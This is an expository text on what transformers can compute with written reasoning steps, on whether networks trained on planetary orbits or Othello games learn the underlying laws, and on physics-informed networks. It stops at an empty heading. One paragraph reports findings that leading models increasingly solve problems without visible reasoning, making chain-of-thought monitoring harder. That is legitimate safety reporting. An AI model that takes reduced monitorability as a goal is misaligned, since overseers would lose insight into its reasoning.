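Writing changes what a transformer can compute because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. The motion of planets and stars shows why this matters. A planet on a circular orbit with period $T$ has turned through $360^\circ\times t/T$ after time $t$, and a single calculation gives the answer for any $t$. For three stars that attract one another, nobody has a practical formula of this kind. Astronomers instead move the system forward in short time steps $\Delta t$. At each one, star $i$ has the acceleration

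$$\mathbf{a}_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{Gm_j(\mathbf{r}_j-\mathbf{r}_i)}{|\mathbf{r}_j-\mathbf{r}_i|^3}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ stands for position and $m$ for mass. The new velocity is $\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{a}_i\Delta t$, and the new position is the old one plus the new velocity times $\Delta t$.

A shallow circuit can do the arithmetic of one time step, but doing a thousand steps is harder. Two swaps of cups combine into one rearrangement that is as easy to store as either swap, but two time steps combine into a longer formula than one, so working in pairs gains little. As far as anyone knows, step 999 has to be finished before step 1,000 can start. A model can do the steps in order by writing down the state after each one and reading it back. If the three stars move in a plane, the state is 12 numbers, two coordinates and two velocity components for each star.

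Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time computation if it writes out intermediate steps. Their transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records what the head wrote and which way it moved. These tokens hold the tape's whole history, so the tape doesn't have to fit inside the network. To find the symbol under the head, attention adds up the past movements to get the head's position, then retrieves the symbol written the last time the head was there.

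The gain depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of $n$ tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still at most TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Any task that needs only a fixed number of states, such as the shell game, and at most what a computer can do in roughly $n^2$ steps |
| Up to any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly P |

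Integrating the three-body orbit falls in the bottom row if the number of time steps is at most a fixed power of the input length. The constructions use an idealised form of attention that averages over the best-matching positions and ignores the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the number of written steps has no limit. Merrill and Sabharwal doubt, however, that anyone could afford to run a large model a polynomial number of times.

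Writing intermediate steps lets a transformer solve more problems, and this can be proved without assuming any conjecture. On an input of $n$ tokens, a one-pass transformer of fixed size performs roughly $n^2$ operations, because each position attends to up to $n$ others. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems solvable in $n^3$ steps are not solvable in about $n^2$, so some polynomial-time problems are beyond one pass. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) extends this result to transformers that already write many steps. For budgets of at least $n$ steps, even a small increase in the exponent, such as from $n$ to $n^{1.01}$, lets them solve additional problems.

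Leading models also increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on text. Both findings are consistent with the theorems, since a deep network can fit many dependent steps into one pass on inputs of ordinary length. The loop in GPT-6 Astra allows more of these steps, but a model with a fixed number of loops would still be within TC⁰.

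### Do errors accumulate?

These theorems assume that the model writes every token correctly. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued in talks since 2023 that errors make language models unsuited to long reasoning. If each step has a probability $e$ of leaving the path to a correct answer, and nothing brings the model back, then $n$ steps all succeed with probability

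$$P=(1-e)^n$$

At 99% accuracy per step, 200 steps all succeed about 13% of the time. A thousand steps would succeed about 0.004% of the time.

The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent, but they may be neither. An average accuracy of 99% per step can produce very different success rates. If one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and the others have no errors, 99% of runs succeed, regardless of their length. If every run of 200 steps contains exactly two errors, none succeeds. Errors probably cluster to some extent, because a model that misreads a problem at the start tends to get many of the later steps wrong.

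Checking has an even larger effect. Suppose that the model checks each step, that the check catches a share $c$ of the errors without rejecting correct work, and that the model redoes whatever fails. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, the step ends up right with probability

$$q=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)c}$$

With $p=0.99$ and $c=0.9$, $q$ is about 0.999, and all 200 steps succeed 82% of the time instead of 13%. If the check catches only half of the errors, they all succeed 37% of the time. Testing final answers also helps. If each attempt has a 13% chance of being correct, sixteen independent attempts have about a 90% chance of including a correct one, which a reliable test can then identify.

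The DeepSeek model described earlier scored 77.9% on competition mathematics with answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens. If each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts. So fatal errors must have been much rarer than that, or the model must have recovered from many of its errors.

A check works less well when it shares the cause of the error. A model that gets a sign convention wrong will probably repeat the mistake when it checks its work, so $c$ is close to zero for that mistake. Checking conservation laws offers some protection. For example, the total energy of three stars must stay constant, so a sudden jump points to a bad step.

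### Representing a law and learning it

A network that could represent Newton's law may still learn something else from the data, because any finite set of measurements fits many rules. Suppose someone measures a force at distances 1, 2 and 3 and finds the strengths 1, 1/4 and 1/9. Newton's rule, $F=1/r^2$ in suitable units, fits all three. So does

$$F=\frac{1}{r^2}+0.1\,(r-1)(r-2)(r-3)$$

because the extra term is zero at each measured distance. At distance 4, Newton's rule gives 0.0625 and the rival gives 0.6625, more than ten times as much. Replacing 0.1 with other numbers produces infinitely many more rivals. Further measurements eliminate some of them, but never all. Kepler's rule and Newton's law are likewise rival fits to the planets of the solar system.

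The random starting parameters, the architecture and the data determine which of these candidates training settles on. A physicist would reject the longer formula because it contains arbitrary numbers and grows without limit at large distances. The usual training loss measures only the errors on the data, so any preference for the simpler law must come from elsewhere. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the shallowness of transformers could help by narrowing the range of rules they can learn, but say they have no evidence for this.

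Three rows of gates can compute parity, yet the theorem on random initialisation described earlier implies that transformers cannot learn it on long inputs. Written steps can help, because a model can go through the string and write "even" or "odd" after each digit. Each new word depends only on the previous word and one more digit, which is far simpler to learn than the parity of the whole string. The model still has to learn to write those steps, and the theorems on computing power do not guarantee that it will. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating such theorems to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

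### What a tool changes

An agent can compute the orbit with a short program, which gives the model far fewer chances to make a mistake. To integrate 1,000 time steps itself, the model has to write 12,000 numbers. Even if each number has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 30%. A 20-line program in which each line has a 99% chance of being right works about 82% of the time, and running it for a million time steps gives the model no further chances to make a mistake. The agent can also run the program again with $\Delta t$ halved to see whether the result changes.

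With such a tool, the limits of TC⁰ no longer restrict the whole system, since an ordinary computer can run any program within its time and memory. They apply only to what the network still does itself, such as choosing the equations, writing the code and interpreting the output. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers, and that one could imagine combining it with symbolic mathematical tools. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he adds that he had not imagined that AI would find proofs itself within five years.

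Some limits remain with any tool. Three-body orbits are often chaotic, so tiny differences grow exponentially and rounding eventually spoils the predicted positions, even in correct programs, including those astronomers use. Web search supplies information instead of computing power, so it is useful to compare agents' scores with and without it. A program can integrate a wrong force law as easily as the right one, so the agent still needs measurements to check the law.

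## Transformers trained on simulated planets, and networks with physics built in

The theorems on computing power don't establish what a transformer will learn from measurements alone. Orbits are a good test because it is possible to describe them accurately without knowing the law behind them. Kepler did so decades before Newton found that law, and a network can also learn to describe orbits without learning the law.

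### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star of between half and five times the Sun's mass and up to ten planets. They left out the planets' tiny pull on one another and recorded positions every week or every six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, covering 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). This produced 20 billion tokens of position data, with no masses, velocities or forces.

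A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next token. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had never seen. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth that of a rule that leaves each planet where it was last seen.

To find out what the network had learned, the team used a method called an inductive bias probe. In a toy case from the same paper, a counter starts on the first of five squares and moves right, moves left or stays. "Right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both leave it on the second square. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on 100 labelled sequences, and look at the labels it gives to other sequences. A network that keeps track of the square should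 give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same one. The researchers repeat this with 100 random labellings to see how the network generalises regardless of the labels. Every network in the test had learned to produce only legal moves. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same label to sequences that end on the same square, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78.

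The state of a planet and its star consists of six numbers: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. The team created 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a weighted sum of these numbers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly. The copies should give close answers for two moments whenever the oracle does. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

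In the force test, which is more direct, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each planet of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. They rescaled the forces so that the strongest force on each orbit had length one, which removes the masses from the problem. The correct output is then an arrow that points at the Sun and whose length is inversely proportional to the square of the planet's distance from it, but the transformer predicted these arrows poorly.

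They went on to fine-tune it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits given numbers, to its predictions for others. The search could combine masses and distance by addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials. Five random samples of the predictions produced five formulas:

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
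|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1m_2/r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The formula for sample 2 always lies between 0.54 and 1, so it describes a force that hardly changes. The search could find the law, since it returned Newton's formula all five times when the team applied it to predictions from an oracle that looked up the two most similar known states.

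Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. This is a little strong, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a search for a short formula returns one even when the numbers follow no formula. It is safer to conclude that no simple law describes the network's predictions.

One objection to the set-up is that no learner could work out a light planet's mass from its coordinates, because that mass cancels out of the planet's motion. Yet the strength of the force depends on that mass, and so do most of the 100 probe tasks. The researchers partly addressed this by revealing the force at two points in every test system, which fixes the constant factor. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each visibly moves the other and the masses can in principle be worked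 out. It did no better, and its predictions gave the formula $F\propto m_1/e^r$. The arrows in the solar system test also didn't depend on mass, so missing information about mass cannot explain the whole failure.

### Bins, noise and context length

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain the failure and fix it. They looked first at the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random embedding, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the transformer that Vafa's team had released, it recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the probe's output, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters.

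They conclude from this that the network cannot have learned the law of gravity, because gravity depends on distance and a network without a good map cannot compute distances. However, the network might store positions in a form that a linear probe misses, and its predictions were too accurate for it to have lost the planets' positions. A poor map seems more like an obstacle to learning the law than proof that the network hasn't learned it.

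In smaller experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins is the easiest way to reduce the data needed, but it makes the predictions coarser.

A network can also take in the coordinates as plain numbers, without bins. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors in the network's predictions, which were fed back in as inputs and grew until the simulated planet fell into its star or flew away. Bins remove some of this error by rounding each prediction to the nearest allowed value. To reduce the problem without bins, the team added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the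 network learned to predict the right next position from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

Even then, Newton's law did not appear. It appeared only when the team also cut the context, the number of past positions that the network can see. They searched the layers for linear readings of the force and of the ellipse's shape:

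| What the probe looked for | R² with a context of 2 positions | R² with a context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted future positions more accurately.

### Two ways to find the next position

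Both methods can be worked by hand. Newton's works like the step-by-step calculation for three stars, except that the planet's velocity has to come from its last two positions, as $(\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t))/\Delta t$. Gravity changes this velocity by $-GM\mathbf r/|\mathbf r|^3$ times $\Delta t$, so the next position is

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx2\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r(t)}{|\mathbf r(t)|^3}\Delta t^2$$

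The experiments use $GM=1$ and $\Delta t=0.2$. With these values, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star at the origin moves 0.2 radians per step. If it is now at $(1,0)$, it was at $(0.9801,-0.1987)$ one step ago. Doubling the current position and subtracting the previous one gives $(1.0199,0.1987)$, where the planet would be next without gravity. Gravity pulls it $0.2^2=0.04$ towards the star, to $(0.9799,0.1987)$. The true next position is $(0.9801,0.1987)$.

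Kepler's method uses no force. Every ellipse with the star at one focus obeys

$$|\mathbf r|=p-\mathbf e\cdot\mathbf r$$

where the number $p$ sets the size of the orbit and the vector $\mathbf e$ gives its elongation and direction. That makes three unknowns, $p$, $e_x$ and $e_y$, and each observed position supplies one equation, so three positions are enough. Suppose the planet has been seen at $(1,0)$, $(0,1.5)$ and $(-3,0)$, at distances of 1, 1.5 and 3. The equations are

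$$1=p-e_x,\qquad1.5=p-1.5\,e_y,\qquad3=p+3e_x$$

and their solution is $p=1.5$, $e_x=0.5$ and $e_y=0$. To find out how far along the ellipse the planet will be, one needs Kepler's rule that the line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. On the circular orbit, three past positions give $p=1$ and $\mathbf e=0$, equal areas mean equal angles, and the next position is exactly $(0.9801,0.1987)$.

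This explains why the long context predicted better. For a single planet, the ellipse is exact for any time step, while this form of Newton's formula is an approximation that must be repeated at every step. Fitting an ellipse is also less sensitive to noise. If each observed position has a random error of typical size $\sigma$, doubling one position and subtracting another produces an error of about $2.2\sigma$, whereas fitting a curve to 100 points averages out much of the noise.

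Training a network only to predict single-planet orbits does not favor Newton's law. The law is more useful in other cases, such as when a second star enters the system and the orbits are no longer ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would handle such unfamiliar cases better.

### How much a context of two proves

The short context removes most of the alternatives to computing an acceleration. Rearranged, the formula above says that

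$$\mathbf a\approx\frac{\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)-2\mathbf r(t)+\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)}{\Delta t^2}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the network's output and its two inputs. If a network predicts well and still holds its inputs in a simple form near its last layer, a linear probe can read the acceleration there, however the network makes its prediction. For wide, gentle orbits, a high R² therefore follows almost trivially from the task, and the stricter definition of a world model quoted earlier excludes trivial consequences of this kind.

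The approximation fails on tight, elongated orbits. The training data include planets that pass within 0.1 of the star, where the gravity term $GM\Delta t^2/r^2$ would be 4 even though the orbit is only 1 unit long. A probe that recovers the correct force there has found more than the weighted sum. Separate R² values for close and distant passages would therefore be more informative than a single overall value.

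The star's mass matters too. Liu and colleagues used $GM=1$ for every orbit, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues varied the mass tenfold, and a model can't infer it from two positions. After the two positions in the circular example, the planet's next position is $x=0.98$ if $GM=1$ but $x=0.94$ if $GM=2$. A model needs at least one more observation to tell these cases apart, so a context of two would fail on the original data. A short context also doesn't strictly rule out Kepler's method, because when the star's mass is known, two positions and the time between them usually determine the whole ellipse. Astronomers call this calculation Lambert's problem.

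Finally, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, while Vafa and colleagues tested behaviour on new tasks. A network might represent the force internally and still fail to use it when it learns a new task.

The later experiments show that the original failure is not a fixed property of transformers, since changing the bins, the noise or the context length changed what the network learned. The assumption that the near future depends only on the recent past holds for most of mechanics, so it does not give the network the law of gravity. But the researchers chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law relates an acceleration to a position.

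### Building energy and forces into the network

Other researchers put much more physics into the design. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, started from a nineteenth-century formulation of mechanics in which one function, the Hamiltonian $H(q,p)$, determines all motion. Here $q$ stands for position and $p$ for momentum, and $H$ is usually the total energy. The equations of motion are

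$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad\frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}$$

For a weight on a spring, in suitable units, $H=(q^2+p^2)/2$. The equations then say that position changes at the rate $p$ and momentum at the rate $-q$, so the weight swings back and forth. An ordinary network would learn these two rates directly. A Hamiltonian network outputs only the single number $H$, and the program obtains the rates by differentiating it. Energy conservation follows automatically, because

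$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{dt}+\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0$$

On simulated pairs of bodies orbiting each other, the ordinary network's predicted paths had completely diverged from the true ones after one orbit, while the Hamiltonian network had accumulated only a small error. But the Hamiltonian network's built-in assumption that energy is conserved was wrong for measurements from a real pendulum. It kept the pendulum's energy roughly constant, when in fact friction was slowly reducing it.

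In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) found that energy conservation, the obvious explanation for the success on orbits, contributed little. A Hamiltonian network exactly conserves the $H$ it has learned, which may differ from the true energy. When Hamiltonian and non-Hamiltonian networks predicted paths equally accurately, they violated conservation of the true energy by similar amounts. The researchers then built one fact of mechanics into an ordinary network, that velocity is the rate of change of position, so it only had to learn the acceleration. This closed most of the gap with Hamiltonian networks on pendulums and springs, and the network could also handle friction. Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage mainly for systems described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much shorter than the one for the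 acceleration.

As in the results on context length, a network does better at mechanics when its design leaves acceleration as the main thing to learn.

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues went further and recovered the law of gravitation from real data. They took 30 years of NASA's positions, at half-hour intervals, for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their graph network treated each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link. For each of the 465 links, the same small neural network took the displacement between the two bodies and produced a vector. The program added up the vectors at each body and divided the sum by a number learned for that body. The researchers then compared the result with the body's true acceleration.

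The design includes Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, so the arrows act as forces and the adjustable numbers as masses. It also includes his third law, by making the arrows on the two bodies in each pair exact opposites. After training, the accelerations were off by about 0.2%, and the simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months.

Symbolic regression then searched more than a hundred million candidate formulas for one that matched the arrows, balancing accuracy against length. The best formula had the form of Newton's law. When the researchers replaced the small neural network with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from about 9% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network did. Some masses remained uncertain because a small moon barely pulls on anything, so the data contain almost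 no information about its mass.

Lemos and colleagues say that their result depended on what they had built in. Besides two of Newton's laws, they assumed that forces act between pairs and depend on relative position, and they rotated the data at random during training so that no direction was special. This left them to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance. That is still a discovery from data, comparable to what Newton did once he had his laws of motion. It shows that orbits contain enough information to recover the law, so the failure of Vafa's transformer reflects the learner and its training task, not just the data.

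### Learning symmetry from examples

Many built-in rules express a symmetry. For example, rotating a whole solar system should leave its energy unchanged and rotate every force with it. Engineers can restrict a network's arithmetic so that this always holds, or train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data, which is called augmentation.

Transformers are fairly well suited to the second approach. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small two-layer transformer to recognise household objects from points on their surfaces. It needed only a few augmented copies of each object to learn that moving or resizing an object doesn't change what it is, and somewhat more for rotations. Combinations of these were harder to learn, and transformations that distort angles were much harder. The network also handled shifts and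 changes of size beyond the range in its training data, although large shifts were hardest.

Part of the reason is that attention, though designed for language, computes its scores as dot products, which don't change when you rotate both vectors together. The points $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$ have the dot product $1\times3+2\times1=5$. A quarter turn moves them to $(-2,1)$ and $(-1,3)$, and the dot product is still $2+3=5$. The learned query and key matrices can break this invariance, but training can also set them to preserve it. In a network trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention pattern stayed nearly the same when the researchers rotated new objects.

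Whether it is better to build symmetry in or to learn it depends on the data and the available compute. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry. With equal compute, the built-in version was more accurate, and its lead widened on smaller datasets. Data augmentation made the ordinary transformer just as data-efficient, but only with thousands of passes through a small dataset. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined 410 image classifiers and found that model size, the amount of data and the training method influenced learned symmetry more than changes to the architecture did. The learned symmetry was weaker on images unlike those in the training set.

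This last weakness matters in physics, where people run simulations for millions of steps. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 networks that predict the forces between atoms. They checked properties that any correct answer must have, such as forces that rotate with the atoms. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry pass that check to within rounding error, while the predictions of those that learn it from augmented data still depend somewhat on direction. Another check concerned energy. If a network predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, the forces may do net work on an atom that travels round a closed loop, so a long simulation gains or loses energy for no physical reason. Models with similar accuracy on standard tests differed by a factor of up to a hundred on these checks. Fine-tuning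 reduced one model's errors on standard tests, but its simulations got worse and finally failed. As with the orbits, accurate predictions on familiar cases did not guarantee that the network's output obeyed physical laws.

Some methods compromise between generic transformers and networks with physics built in. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) added a training objective that rewards a generic transformer for rotating its internal description of a molecule when the molecule is rotated, and the network learned to do so approximately. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes the choice between the two approaches as unsettled and calls for more systematic comparisons.

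### One network for many kinds of flow

The orbit experiments used one kind of system, but several groups have trained single networks on many kinds, hoping that variety will produce more general knowledge, as it seems to with text. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (Wiesner, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes the General Physics Transformer, which was trained on 1.8 terabytes of simulations, including shock waves, heat convection and flow around obstacles. It receives a few successive snapshots of a fluid, cut into patches that serve as tokens. The input doesn't specify which equations apply or how much time separates the snapshots, so the network has to infer both from how the fluid changes.

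This transformer has some physics built in as well. The program calculates how steeply each quantity varies in space and time and adds this to the input. The transformer then outputs only a rate of change, and a standard numerical rule computes the next state $X$:

$$X_{t+\Delta t}=X_t+\frac{\partial X}{\partial t}\,\Delta t$$

Its typical error over a single step was about a seventh of the next-best multi-physics model's. A plain convolutional network without special physics beat two of the three rival transformers, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the ranking. Over 24 steps, errors accumulated in every model, and the researchers say none could replace a conventional numerical solver. They also report plausible predictions for physical systems absent from the training data.

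Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, tried a harder kind of generalisation with Walrus, another transformer trained on many simulated fluids. They chose the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, which occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a light one and the two mix in growing fingers. The thickness of the mixed layer grows roughly as

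$$h\approx\alpha\,A\,g\,t^2$$

where $A$ measures the difference in density, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\alpha$ is a number that theory does not settle. Idealised simulations give an $\alpha$ of 0.02 to 0.03, and most laboratory experiments give 0.06 to 0.07. Physicists have argued about the discrepancy for decades.

Walrus had not been trained on this instability, and at first it failed completely. After fine-tuning on three simulations, it reproduced the growth rate, the shapes of the fingers and the distribution of energy across scales. The team then fine-tuned a version on six two-dimensional slices of idealised simulations and gave it the opening frames of laboratory experiments. Its predictions did not match the early stages, but the predicted mixed layer later grew at close to the laboratory rate, with $\alpha$ near 0.07, although the network had not been trained on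 any laboratory data. It also correctly predicted slower mixing in a fluid whose density layers resist mixing, a case absent from its training data.

The laboratory result supports the leading explanation for the discrepancy, that real experiments begin with larger disturbances than idealised simulations do. It also shows that a network trained on simulations can respond sensibly to conditions outside them, which counts against the view that such networks only interpolate between examples. However, $\alpha$ is a single number, and a network can get it right without having learned the equations of fluid motion. The initial failure shows that broad training had not taught Walrus laws that it could apply to a new kind of flow without examples. The training had made it quick to learn from a handful of examples, which is the kind of improvement in inductive bias that Vafa and colleagues looked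 for in their orbit transformer and did not find.

### What small networks say about large language models

Small networks trained from scratch are useful evidence because researchers know everything in the training data and can change one thing at a time, such as the number of bins or the length of the context, and train again. Doing this with a leading language model would be too expensive. With this control, the orbit experiments establish that a transformer can predict a system almost perfectly without having learned a usable form of its law. Predicting physics texts well is therefore not enough to show that a language model understands physics.

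The experiments are much weaker evidence of what a language model will fail to do. The orbit transformer had no written physics to draw on and had to give each answer in a single pass. A reasoning model can work out the accelerations step by step and reject a formula that doesn't fit them, and an agent can run the same symbolic regression software the researchers used.

Language models may also have a different inductive bias. *Understanding Inductive Bias in the Era of Large-Scale Pretraining with Scientific Data* (Gruver, 2025) argues from experiments that training on text biases language models toward simple functions, and that this bias carries over to numbers. Such a bias would favour $m_1m_2/r^2$ over a sine of an inverse sine. It let language models outperform specialised networks at forecasting time series and generating crystal structures. But they did badly at predicting the properties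 of molecules, which Gruver traces to how numbers are split into tokens. The trouble with bins may therefore have a counterpart in language models. The three language models to which Vafa and colleagues gave raw orbit data also predicted the forces poorly for the most part.

Gravitation is an awkward test of whether a language model can infer a law from measurements, because the model may answer correctly from memory. Researchers have to give it data from a law that no textbook contains.

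## What methods developed for games contribute

People use work on games to support two claims about physics. The first is that a network trained only on lists of moves learns the state of the board, which would make it more plausible that a network trained on measurements learns the state of a physical system. The second is that AlphaZero's training method works in science as well as in chess. These claims need separate evidence because the networks in the board studies learn by next-token prediction, without rewards or tree search, while AlphaZero didn't have to discover the board. Its programmers supplied both the board and the rules.

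### Finding the board inside the network

Most of the board studies use Othello, a game with black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

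In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where players can place a disc. The network received no rules and no information that the squares form a grid. Training reduced the rate at which its top prediction was an illegal move from 93% to 0.01%. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of training every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

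They then used probes to test whether the network represented the board. A linear probe trained to label each square black, white or empty was wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with an extra layer, which can recover more complicated patterns, was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probe had failed. The network predicts moves for whichever player is next, so it records whether a disc belongs to that player or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time. Converting "mine" into "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is. Changing either the owner or the turn changes the colour, which is a parity relationship that no weighted sum can compute. This supports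 the earlier caution that, although a linear probe recovered the orbit transformer's coordinates only roughly, the network may have stored them in another form.

Nanda and his co-authors also tested whether the network uses this board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the vector for "mine" at that square to the network's activity at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.10. Li's team had obtained a similar result with a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game can reach. Since changing the board changes the predicted moves, the board is more than a by-product that a probe can detect.

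In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one network.

### Why the same network can fail on a new task

Vafa and colleagues also ran their random-label test on Othello networks, using boards instead of the counter's squares and 100 labelled examples for each labelling. All the networks were good at predicting legal moves, with an accuracy of about 90% according to the paper's main text and 99.2% to 99.9% according to its appendix.

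On the same scale from 0 to 1, the transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same label to different sequences that lead to the same board, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no training on games before the 100 examples scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on millions of games had not made the network more likely to base its answers in a new task on the board.

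The transformer was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). The team also fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, and its reconstructions often allowed exactly the right moves even when some discs were wrong. A disc in a crowded part of the board can often be either colour without changing which moves are legal.

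These findings are compatible with those of Li and Nanda because the experiments test different things. Probes and edits show that the network represents the board and uses it to predict moves. The test with random labels shows what the network relies on when it has to learn a new task from a few examples. The network also represents the latest move and the set of legal moves, and fine-tuning can draw on any of these quantities. It is likely to use legal moves, because the original training made the network compute them for its output. A network trained on orbits could likewise represent the force on a planet and use it to predict the next position, yet fail to use it when researchers fine-tune the network to output the force.

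The failure was also only partial. Random labels are an unusually hard test, because two boards that differ by a single disc may have opposite labels. What the transformer had learned about the board from games did help when the answer depended on the board in a simple way. It reached 95.6% accuracy at telling whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained from scratch.

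A network can also contain both a correct representation of the board and shortcuts that predict legal moves without using it. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A larger share of the empty squares are legal late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. This cannot directly explain the result with random labels, which came from ten-move openings.

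Training data also affect how well a network learns the state of a game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an earlier study by Vafa and others, which found that a network trained on championship games did not treat the same board as the same state. It predicted a move after one opening but rejected that move after another opening that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network trained on random games did not have this problem, probably because random play contains no habits to copy. If the same is true in physics, a wide variety of trajectories should teach a network more about the state than many similar ones.

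A successful probe is weak evidence without an edit or a test of behaviour. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained networks on checkers. The largest network trained on human games produced 99% legal output, while those trained on random games rarely produced a valid game. Yet probes recovered the board about equally well from both.

### From moves on a board to steps in a proof

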